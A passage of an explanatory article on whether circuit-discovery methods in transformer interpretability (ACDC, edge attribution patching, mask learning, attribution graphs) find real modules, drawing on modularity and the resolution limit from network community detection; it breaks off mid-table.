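# Do Circuit-Discovery Methods Find Real Modules or Artifacts of the Partitioning Method?

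## What counts as a circuit, a module and a partition

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. One of its main products is the circuit, a small part of a network that, according to the researchers who found it, carries out one particular behaviour. Researchers traced the first circuits by hand, and since 2023 they have also had algorithms that search for them. Network scientists have been looking for groups in large graphs for longer. Their community-detection algorithms divide a social network or a map of brain connections into densely connected groups. They learned that these groups can look convincing but reflect the algorithm's settings, or chance, more than the network. Whether circuits have the same problem depends first on what people mean by a circuit.

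### A transformer as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every possible next token. For each token position it keeps a running vector, a list of numbers known as the residual stream. Layer by layer, components read this vector, compute something from it and add the result back. Attention heads move information from one token position to another. MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the vector at each position separately, and consist of many simple units called neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum (leaving out normalisation steps):

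$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector for the input tokens, and the other terms are what the attention heads and the MLP block of layer $k$ added.

The sum can be represented as a graph. The nodes are heads and MLP blocks, or single neurons in a finer-grained version, and an edge runs from an earlier node to a later one that reads its output. All edges point forward, so the graph has no loops. Every component writes into the same stream, so almost every node has an edge to almost every node in later layers. We therefore learn little from which edges exist, and the interesting differences are in how much each edge matters.

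A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that researchers credit with a behaviour. The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the 144 heads produce most of this behaviour. Some mark the name that has occurred twice, others keep attention off that name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. If each head is counted separately at each token position, the circuit contains 1.1% of the total.

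This circuit is for a task, which researchers represent with a set of similar sentences. Other studies look for the circuit behind a single prompt. In both cases, "circuit" is an operational term for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) states. Whether a subgraph counts as a circuit therefore depends on how researchers draw the graph, choose the edges and measure recovery.

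### Removing a part and measuring what changes

To learn whether a component matters, researchers take its contribution away and run the model again. This is ablation, and something has to go in the component's place. For a name mover head in the Mary sentence, the usual options are:

- Zero ablation: replace the head's output with a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation: replace it with the head's average output over many similar sentences, so that the vector still indicates "a name" but no longer "Mary".
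- Resampling ablation: replace it with the head's output on another sentence, say "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to".

Wang and colleagues point out that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, in which case replacing that output with zeros disturbs them for reasons unrelated to the task. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how models compensate for damage, favours resampling, which inserts activations from other inputs, because the network produces every inserted value on some real input. Resampling is also easy to do. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes shifting the activations along a batch of 25 inputs, so that each input receives those of another.

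*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resampling ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference sentences. The choice of reference sentences therefore determines what the experiment tests. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names because every ordinary task sentence repeats a name. Averaging over the ordinary sentences would have preserved the fact that a name repeats, which helps to solve the task.

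Activation patching gives more control. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. The first run uses a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves the activations. The second uses a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's activation with the saved clean value. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark. The experiment will miss a component that only encodes "the answer is a city", because it does the same thing in both prompts.

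Patching also works in the other direction, by copying clean activations into a corrupted run. According to Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, this tests whether a component suffices to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run (resampling ablation) tests whether the behaviour needs it. Suppose component C produces the right answer only when both A and B supply the right input. Restoring A alone does not restore the behaviour, because B still holds the corrupted value, but corrupting either one breaks it. If C needs only one of the two, restoring either repairs the behaviour, and corrupting either alone has no effect. Something close to this second case happens in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues found backup name mover heads that take over the copying when the regular ones are ablated.

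All of these experiments need a number for "the behaviour". A model's raw score for a token is its logit, and the logit difference subtracts the wrong answer's logit from the right one's: logit("Mary") − logit("John"). GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on this task, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one ($e^{3.56} \approx 35$). For patching, Zhang and Nanda rescale the measure so that 0 means no better than the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery:

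$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Heimersheim and Nanda describe how a patch can seem to partly restore a model's performance when it has only broken the model. Suppose the clean run has a logit difference of 3 and the corrupted run has −3. A patch that makes the model score both answers equally gives a difference of 0, which counts as a "recovery" of 0.5.

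KL divergence compares the whole output instead of two tokens. For the full model's next-token probabilities $P$ and the altered model's $Q$, it is $\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$, which is zero only when the two agree on every token. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 60%, "John" 20% and "the" 20%, and an ablation changes these to 30%, 10% and 60%. Mary is still three times as likely as John, so the logit difference is unchanged, but the KL divergence is 0.33. The drawback is that KL divergence also includes changes unrelated to the task.

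### Selecting one group and dividing the whole graph

Circuit discovery usually starts from a behaviour and selects one subgraph for it, leaving everything else outside the circuit. Circuits for two behaviours may share heads, and many heads may belong to no known circuit.

Community detection usually starts from the graph alone and returns a partition, which divides all the nodes into non-overlapping groups. Many of its algorithms look for the partition with the highest modularity, a score that compares the number of links inside groups with the number expected by chance. *Hierarchical modularity in human brain functional networks* (2010), a typical application, divides a whole brain network into modules and smaller modules within them. Nobody knew the correct partition of the brain network, so the study also tested its algorithm on simulated networks with a known structure. A partition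 of the attention heads in GPT-2 small would have to assign all 144 to groups, including the 118 that Wang and colleagues left out of their circuit.

A module is a group of components that interact more with each other than with the rest of the network and do a job separable from other jobs. A selected subgraph or a group in a partition is not necessarily a module. A graph has a huge number of partitions, because a partition only assigns each node to a group. Whether the groups in any partition are modules depends on how the network's components interact and what they do.

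### Four claims in "this circuit is real"

Calling a circuit real may mean that its parts are more tightly connected than would be expected by chance. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) calls this structural modularity and distinguishes it from functional modularity, in which components are somewhat independent and specialised in what they do. Researchers can test for structural modularity without ablation by comparing the network with a null model, a randomised version of it. This comparison does not show how the group affects behaviour, because a tightly connected group could be inactive on the task in question.

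Most circuit papers test a causal claim. Barez and colleagues score necessity as the share of performance lost when the circuit is ablated, and sufficiency as the share that remains when everything else is ablated. If ablating a circuit cut the logit difference from 3.56 to 0.89, its necessity would be 0.75. They report that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and recommend comparing each score with that of random groups of the same size. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) formalizes such comparisons with null hypotheses such as "the candidate circuit is less faithful than 90% of random circuits".

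A group can pass a causal test without being specific to the behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still do the name task well after they knocked out any single MLP block except the first. But Zhang and Nanda note that the first block strongly influences GPT-2's output on any task, so its necessity here doesn't show that it is devoted to names. Barez and colleagues measure specificity as a group's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a set of controls. A group that affects five behaviours equally scores 0.2 on each. The score's reliability depends on the choice of controls.

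Neuroscience has a stricter standard called double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, applied it to small recurrent networks trained on several cognitive tasks. In one type of network, ablating the neurons most associated with each of two unrelated tasks gave a dissociation score of 0.00. They then searched for directions in the network's activity, each a mixture of many neurons, and ablating those raised the score to 0.47. So a failure to find modules among the nodes of a graph may only mean that the nodes are the wrong units to group.

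The remaining claim, identifiability, is that no other group does as well. This can easily be false. If either A or B is enough to produce the answer, a circuit containing A and a circuit containing B can both reproduce the behaviour, so two teams could honestly publish different circuits.

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria: it performs the task as well as the full model (faithfulness), it contains all the nodes the model uses for the task (completeness), and it contains no irrelevant nodes (minimality). The circuit failed the hardest of the tests, but even a perfect score would not have shown that it was a module. The criteria concern only what causes a single behaviour, not how tightly the 26 heads are connected or what else they do.

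### Why modules would help, and what an artifact costs

Simon (1962) made the classic case for caring about modules in *The Architecture of Complexity*. He imagined a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours the temperature is nearly even within each room but still differs between rooms, and after a few days it is nearly the same everywhere. In a matrix of the heat flow rates between cubicles, sorted by room, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal and the numbers outside the blocks are small. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. In the short run each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to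 describe the building.

Modules greatly reduce the work of understanding a system. A system of 144 parts has 10,296 pairs that might interact. If the parts fell into 12 modules of 12, there would be 792 pairs of parts inside modules and 66 pairs of modules to understand, 858 in all.

Simon's parable of two watchmakers is about evolution, but it also applies to repair. Tempus and Hora both build watches of 1,000 parts. When interrupted, Tempus loses the whole unfinished watch, while Hora, who builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, loses only the current subassembly. Simon estimated that if the chance of interruption is one in a hundred at each part, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. An engineer working on a network of true modules would have Hora's advantage, and could remove or rebuild a faulty module without disturbing the others.

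It is unclear how far transformers fit this picture. Their components all share one residual stream, so any near-decomposability has to come from some interactions being weaker than others. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) treats decomposability as a matter of degree, from fully decomposable systems to fully integrated ones. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, in an introduction to a reprint of Simon's essay, thought Simon a little optimistic because connections that cut across the hierarchy are nonlinear, which makes their effects hard to predict even if they are few. Simon himself suggested that complex systems without such a hierarchy might largely escape our observation and understanding, so the world could look modular partly because we miss the systems that aren't. A language model could likewise look modular partly because the method used to study it can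 only output compact groups.

An artifact is a group whose membership reflects the method's settings or chance instead of the model's organisation. It does little harm in a diagram, but it can mislead an engineer who ablates a circuit to remove a dangerous capability. If rival routes exist, the capability partly survives. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that backup components compensated for about 70% of a lost contribution. If the circuit is not specific to the capability, ablating it also damages abilities the engineer meant to keep. An engineer who only monitors the circuit will miss the behaviour when it runs through other components. Barez and colleagues caution that even a causally validated mechanism does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour, and an artifact is a weaker basis for control than such a mechanism.

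## How circuit-discovery methods choose what to keep

Researchers call the task with Mary and John indirect object identification (IOI), and it has become the standard test for circuit-discovery methods. Wang and colleagues made its prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3% of the prompts. The model is small enough to make slow experiments practical, and researchers can compare a new method's output with the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand.

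"Interpretability in the Wild" traced its circuit backwards from the model's output. The researchers replaced each attention head's output with its output on a sentence with other names, and looked for heads where this directly changed the final logits. These included the name movers. They then looked for heads that changed where the name movers attend, and continued this way towards the input. At each step a person decided which effects were large enough to follow, whereas automatic methods use a rule.

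### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. The analyst supplies the model's graph $G$, a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each prompt, and a threshold $\tau$. ACDC then works as follows:

1. Start with a candidate circuit $H$ that contains the whole graph.
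2. Go through the nodes from the output back to the input. At each node, take the incoming edges in turn and replace what the edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much further this moves the predictions from those of the full model. If $D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{without edge}}) - D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$, delete the edge for good.
4. Stop after the last edge. The circuit is whatever remains in $H$.

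The analyst doesn't choose the circuit's size directly. A larger $\tau$ deletes more edges.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It did less well on the IOI task, where it missed the "negative name movers", heads that lower the correct name's logit, when it used the logit difference as its measure. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

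On two toy transformers built to run a known algorithm, ACDC performed poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. In one experiment, the order in which it visited the edges also changed the result.

### Estimating every edge from gradients

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests, which is too slow for large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, describes it as a first-order approximation to the effect of patching each edge. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$:

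$$s_{\text{EAP}}(u \to v) = (\tilde{x}_u - x_u)^\top \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v}$$

Here $x_u$ is $u$'s output on the clean prompt, $\tilde{x}_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, $z_v$ is the input to $v$, and $L$ is the measure of behaviour. The formula multiplies the change in $u$'s output by the slope of $L$ at the clean prompt. One backward pass gives the slopes for every edge.

A slope at one point is a bad guide if the response is curved. It may be flat at the clean prompt even though a large change would matter a lot. EAP-IG (the IG stands for integrated gradients) therefore averages the slope over $m$ points on the way from the corrupted input $\tilde{e}$ to the clean input $e$, usually about five:

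$$s_{\text{IG}}(u \to v) = (\tilde{x}_u - x_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v}\right|_{\tilde{e} + \frac{k}{m}(e - \tilde{e})}$$

One version of EAP-IG interpolates the input, and another interpolates activations inside the model. *CircuitKIT* recommends EAP-IG as its default method, although EAP-IG's scores vary with the sample of prompts.

Both formulas produce a list of scores, which the analyst must then turn into a circuit, for example by keeping the top $n$ edges or by building outwards from the output so that the circuit stays connected. Ranking by absolute size keeps edges that work against the answer, while ranking by signed score drops them. The choice of ranking can make a large difference. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) applied EAP to attention heads and measured the damage from removing the top-ranked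 heads, on a scale where 1 is the damage from patching every head. The damage averaged 0.39 with absolute scores and 0.56 with signed scores.

### Learning a mask

Mask learning searches for the whole circuit together. Each component $i$ gets a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1 and passes on the mixture $m_i \cdot \text{clean} + (1-m_i)\cdot\text{corrupted}$. Gradient descent then adjusts all the masks to make this loss small:

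$$D_{KL}(\text{full model}\,\|\,\text{masked model}) + \lambda \sum_i \text{penalty}(m_i)$$

The first term rewards faithfulness and the second rewards dropping components, so $\lambda$ largely controls the circuit's size. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) put masks on components ranging from whole transformer blocks to single neurons. During training, they add noise to each mask, stretch the result beyond the range from 0 to 1, and clip it back to that range, which sets many masks to exactly 0 or 1. After a fixed training period, they round every mask to 0 or 1, and removing a block also removes all its neurons. Their IOI circuit needs every MLP block, but their Greater-Than circuit works without most of them. Wang and colleagues had left all the MLP blocks active and searched only among heads.

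Edge Pruning (Bhaskar et al., 2024) masks edges. DiscoGP, presented in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu et al., 2024), masks both edges and individual weights. It also adds a completeness term to the loss, which favors circuits whose removal leaves the model doing no better than guessing.

DiscoGP also ablates with zeros. Yu and colleagues argue that patched-in values preserve traces of the original information, and report that well-known circuits from earlier work perform almost at random when everything outside them is set to zero. This doesn't settle which circuits are right, because zeroing also removes constant offsets, which could cause some of the drop.

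Most mask training produces a circuit of one size, and other sizes need new runs. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, MAttr, that avoids these extra runs by drawing a random circuit size at every training step. MAttr learns a single ranking of components, and the circuit of any size consists of the top-ranked components.

### Attribution graphs over learned features

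An attention head or an MLP block may do several unrelated jobs, so attribution graphs use learned features as nodes instead. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that ideally stands for one recognisable thing, such as "a city in Texas". Researchers obtain features by training a second network to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary.

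Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They replace the model's MLP blocks with a network of features and run the resulting model on one prompt. They hold the attention patterns fixed at their values on that prompt, so each feature's direct effect on a later feature is its activation multiplied by a connection strength. Whatever the features fail to reproduce enters the graph as "error" nodes. They then keep the nodes and edges that carry most of the influence on the output. Researchers group related features by hand, though some later work uses clustering algorithms.

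The result describes one prompt and a substitute network, so a group in it could come from the dictionary instead of the model. Features are also not necessarily better units. In *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), features from sparse autoencoders, a common kind of dictionary, were no better than neurons for locating a known concept inside a model.

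All these methods depend on the prompts, the corrupted prompts, the choice of nodes and the measure of behaviour. Each one also has settings of its own:

| Method | What it keeps | Further choices for the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Edges whose removal raises the KL divergence by at least $\tau$ | $\tau$; visiting order |
| EAP and EAP-IG | Edges with the highest estimated effects | Number of edges; signed or absolute scores; whether the circuit must be connected; where to take the gradients |
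| Learned masks | Components whose masks survive the penalty | $\lambda$; starting values; rounding rule; extra terms such as completeness |
| Attribution graphs | Features and edges with the most influence on the output | Dictionary; what to hold fixed; cut-offs; how to group features |

### When either of two paths is enough

Wang and colleagues imagined a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and answers correctly if either one works. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built a tiny version of it. Two heads, A and B, each send the value 1 to a final unit, or 0 after ablation. The unit computes

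$$f(a,b) = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - a - b)$$

which is 1 if at least one head is active and 0 if neither is. The methods disagree about this model even though nothing in it is uncertain.

**Greedy removal** keeps whichever path it visits last. Suppose $f=1$ means a 90% probability for the correct one of two answers, and $f=0$ means 50%. The KL divergence between these is 0.37. If ACDC runs with $\tau = 0.1$ and visits A first, it deletes A, because B still produces the answer and the output doesn't change. Removing B would then raise the KL divergence from 0 to 0.37, which is above $\tau$, so B stays. If ACDC visits B first, it returns A instead, which is also perfectly faithful.

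Single ablation gives both paths a score of zero, since $f(0,1)=f(1,0)=1$, although ablating both loses the answer completely. EAP also gives both zero, because $f$ is flat when both heads are on. EAP-IG does better, giving each path about 0.5, because as both heads are scaled up together from 0 to 1, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second.

**Mask learning** has no unique solution when either of two paths can produce the answer. With a simple penalty on the sum of the masks, any two mask values that add up to 1 are equally good, including (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). Chen and colleagues found that Edge Pruning kept one path and that the masks' starting values determined which one. A completeness term like DiscoGP's would favour keeping both, because a path left out of the circuit could still produce the answer.

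The direction of patching matters just as much. Corrupting either path in a clean run (noising) has no effect, so neither path seems to belong to the circuit. Restoring either path in a corrupted run (denoising) raises $f$ from 0 to 1, so both seem to belong. Most discovery methods use noising, so they tend to miss parts that have a substitute.

Chen and colleagues ran ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small with both noising and denoising, then combined the results. Removing the combined circuits damaged the model more than removing noising-only circuits of the same size. The combined circuits also varied less. Over 30 random seeds on IOI, with 1,000-edge circuits, the average number of edges that differed between two circuits fell by about 22 for ACDC, 90 for Edge Pruning and 5 for EAP. EAP has little variation to remove because it misses both alternative paths instead of picking one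 at random.

Faithfulness hardly changed, so a researcher who checked only faithfulness would not have noticed the missing paths.

### Backups in real models

Language models contain this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They identified eight backup heads that took over. Four had already closely resembled name movers, while others had been doing something different before the knockout.

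They also looked for sets of heads whose removal affected their circuit and the full model differently. Removing the worst set left the circuit's logit difference 3.09 away from the model's, a gap equal to 87% of the intact model's logit difference. So even a hand-made circuit that included the known backups did not capture all of the model's backup mechanisms.

Wang and colleagues suspected that networks compensate for ablated components because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues found this self-repair even in models trained without dropout, where later layers compensated for an ablated attention layer.

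Backups can even reverse a ranking. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect of noising on the IOI heads and got 0.74 for the backup name movers and only 0.14 for the primary ones. When they held downstream components at their clean values during the ablation, so that none could compensate, the effect rose to 1.16 for the primary heads and fell to 0.60 for the backups. But when they built the same technique into an automatic discovery method, holding all the eligible components fixed made its circuits worse on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1 8B. On a Qwen model, it improved specificity but reduced necessity and faithfulness.

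### Comparing the methods

Mueller and colleagues set up MIB because researchers had been judging each new method with different tests. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, on four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The benchmark measures the faithfulness $f$ of each, where 0 is the fully ablated model and 1 is the full model, and summarises the curve in two ways:

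$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

Here $k$ is the circuit's share of the edges. Circuits with a high CPR perform the task well. Those with a low CMD behave like the full model, including any parts that hurt performance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CMD for explaining the full algorithm a model uses.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a model with a known IOI circuit. For this model they report how reliably each method ranks true circuit edges above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Some of their results:

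| Method | CMD, IOI, GPT-2 small | CMD, IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Finding the known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

EAP-IG on inputs was the best method on average across the benchmark. Surprisingly, exact patching did worse than random on the known circuit, even though it computes the effects that EAP only estimates. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that testing edges one at a time is a poor guide to the effect of removing many at once. On GPT-2 small, five methods have CMD scores within 0.01 of each other, but they may have chosen different edges.

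Later entries improved the scores. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task: Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods* (2025) combined edge pruning with three EAP methods and took first place on the leaderboard. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task: Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection* (2025) built circuits from edge scores in a new way and beat the standard greedy construction on almost all models and tasks. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) scores about as well as EAP and EAP-IG.

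By September 2026 MAttr ranked first, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. Circuits that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so MAttr's score means that, averaged over circuit sizes, its circuits favour the right answer several times as strongly as the full model does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR has no upper limit and gives most of its weight to large circuits. A random ranking gets about 0.25 just from circuits that keep at least half of the components.

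Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared MAttr's published circuits with those from their own method, JuntaLearner, on MIB's twelve combinations of model and task. They summed $1 - \text{CMD}$ over the twelve combinations, so the maximum score is 12. JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and MAttr scored 1.0, mostly because MAttr's circuits overshoot. MAttr still recovered the behaviour with smaller circuits.

MAttr optimises for preserving the behaviour when everything outside the circuit is patched, while JuntaLearner optimises for destroying the behaviour when the circuit itself is patched. In a separate test on fifteen combinations of model and task, MAttr was more faithful than JuntaLearner's default setting in eight. Removing JuntaLearner's circuits did more damage to the target task than removing MAttr's in twelve combinations, and in thirteen after subtracting the damage to other tasks.

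## The smallest module that modularity can detect

Community detection has no behaviour to test a group against, so it scores a partition on the links alone, most often by modularity. A few lines of algebra show that in a large enough graph, the partition with the highest modularity merges groups that are plainly separate. A better search algorithm does not fix this, because the error comes from the score.

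### What modularity measures

The obvious way to find communities is to look for the division with the fewest links between groups. Newman (2006), in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, points out that this has a useless solution, which is to put every node in one group. Modularity instead compares the links inside groups with the number that chance would produce:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2L}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2L}\right)\delta(c_i, c_j)$$

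- $A_{ij}$ is 1 if a link joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and 0 if not. In a weighted graph it is the weight of the link.
- $k_i$ is the degree of node $i$, meaning its number of links (or their total weight).
- $L$ is the number of links in the whole graph (or their total weight).
- $c_i$ is the group that contains node $i$, and $\delta(c_i, c_j)$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are in the same group and 0 otherwise.

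The term $k_i k_j / 2L$ comes from a null model in which all links are cut in half and the $2L$ ends are rejoined at random, so each node keeps its degree. Each of node $i$'s $k_i$ ends has a chance of about $k_j/2L$ of joining one of node $j$'s. In a graph with 100 links, a node with four links and a node with five would share 0.1 links on average. If the two are in the same group, a link between them adds 0.9 to the sum, and a missing link subtracts 0.1. The sum counts each pair twice, and dividing by $2L$ turns the total into a share of all links.

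Collecting the terms group by group gives an equivalent formula that is easier to work with:

$$Q = \sum_s \left[\frac{l_s}{L} - \left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $l_s$ is the number of links inside group $s$, and $d_s$ is the sum of its nodes' degrees. Putting the whole graph in one group gives a modularity of $1 - 1 = 0$. A graph made of ten identical groups with no links between them scores 0.9. Researchers have usually treated a value above 0.3 or 0.4 as a clear sign of modules, although random graphs can also score that high.

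### How Louvain and Leiden search for the best partition

Finding the partition with the highest modularity is NP-hard, which in practice means that nobody can do it exactly for large graphs. Most researchers use an approximate algorithm. The best known is Louvain, which Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*:

1. Put every node in a group of its own.
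2. Go through the nodes in turn. Move each one to whichever neighbour's group raises $Q$ the most, or leave it where it is if no move raises $Q$. Continue until no single move helps.
3. Build a smaller graph in which each group becomes one node. The links between two groups become one link with their total weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the smaller graph until $Q$ stops rising.

Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found that this procedure can produce disconnected groups. Suppose one node is the only link between two halves of a group, and step 2 moves it to another group. The two halves may still stay grouped together, because the algorithm considers moving only one node at a time and each remaining node may already be in its best position. Step 3 then turns the disconnected group into a single node, which the algorithm can never split. In their tests on six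 large networks, up to 25% of Louvain's communities were badly connected, and up to 16% were disconnected.

Leiden, their replacement for Louvain, adds a refinement between steps 2 and 3. Inside each group, it starts again from single nodes and merges only those with strong enough connections to the group. A group can then enter the smaller graph as several nodes, which later moves can separate. Leiden guarantees connected communities and usually reaches higher scores. On a co-authorship network of computer scientists, the best modularity rose from 0.8262 with Louvain to 0.8387 with Leiden. A higher score helps only if the partition is also closer to the truth.

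### When merging two groups raises the score

Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, asked what happens to $Q$ when two groups merge. Call them $A$ and $B$, with $l_{AB}$ links between them. Those links now fall inside a group, so the first term of the sum gains $l_{AB}/L$. The second term was $(d_A^2 + d_B^2)/4L^2$ and becomes $(d_A + d_B)^2/4L^2$, which is larger by $d_A d_B/2L^2$. The total change is therefore

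$$\Delta Q = \frac{l_{AB}}{L} - \frac{d_A d_B}{2L^2}$$

and merging raises the score whenever

$$l_{AB} > \frac{d_A d_B}{2L}$$

The right-hand side is the number of links between $A$ and $B$ that the null model predicts. If the rest of the graph grows while $A$ and $B$ stay the same, $L$ increases and the predicted number shrinks. Once it falls below one, even a single link between $A$ and $B$ exceeds it, so merging them raises $Q$ no matter how dense each group is.

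Suppose each group has $l$ internal links, one link to the other group and one link to the rest of the graph. Its total degree is $2l + 2$, so merging wins when $(l+1)^2 < L/2$, or roughly when

$$l < \sqrt{L/2}$$

This is the resolution limit for groups with as few outside links as possible. Groups with more links between them can merge at larger sizes, in the extreme case with up to $L/4$ internal links each. Fortunato and Barthélemy conclude that a group of any size could be several modules, and that the risk is greatest for groups with about $\sqrt{2L}$ internal links or fewer.

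ACDC's graph of GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. In an ordinary undirected network with that many links, two groups with fewer than about 126 internal links each could merge because of a single link between them. ACDC's whole Greater-Than circuit is smaller than that. Pruning the graph first to its 1,000 strongest edges would lower the limit to about 22 links, so the pruning threshold also affects how small a module the algorithm can detect, even if the researcher chose it only to remove noise.

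### A ring of cliques

The standard demonstration uses a ring of $n$ cliques, which are groups in which every node links to every other. Each clique has $m$ nodes, and a single link joins each pair of neighbouring cliques. Each clique is clearly a community.

A clique has $m(m-1)/2$ internal links and two links to its neighbours, so its total degree is $d = m(m-1) + 2$. The ring has $L = nd/2$ links. Between two neighbouring cliques, the null model predicts

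$$\frac{d^2}{2L} = \frac{d}{n} = \frac{m(m-1)+2}{n}$$

links, and the actual number is one. Merging neighbours therefore wins once $n$ exceeds $m(m-1)+2$. For cliques of five nodes the threshold is 22:

| Cliques in the ring | Links in the graph | Predicted links between neighbours | $Q$, each clique separate | $Q$, neighbours in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 220 | 1.10 | 0.859 | 0.855 |
| 22 | 242 | 1.00 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
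| 30 | 330 | 0.73 | 0.876 | 0.888 |
| 300 | 3,300 | 0.07 | 0.906 | 0.948 |

With 300 cliques, groups of five neighbouring cliques score 0.965, more than pairs do, even though this partition is worse because it merges more cliques into each module.

Two neighbouring cliques have the same nodes and links in the ring of 20 as in the ring of 30, and the ten extra cliques could all be on the opposite side of the ring. The extra cliques still change whether modularity groups the two together, because its null model lets every link end join any other end in the graph, at any distance. Adding link ends elsewhere in the graph therefore lowers the number of links the model predicts between any particular pair of groups. *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (Pozo Montaño and Taboh, 2026) describes the resolution limit as a direct consequence of the global null model.

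Blondel and colleagues ran Louvain on the ring of 30 cliques. The first pass found the individual cliques, and the second merged them into pairs, which is the true maximum of $Q$. They suggest keeping the intermediate partitions because these may also be meaningful. This is sensible, but a user could not justify choosing the first pass over the second by modularity and would have to know already that the cliques were the right answer.

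### The limit in real networks

Fortunato and Barthélemy also looked for merged groups in five real networks. They maximised modularity with simulated annealing, a slow but accurate search, and then maximised it again inside each group they found.

| Network | Links | Groups at the highest $Q$ | Groups after dividing each one again |
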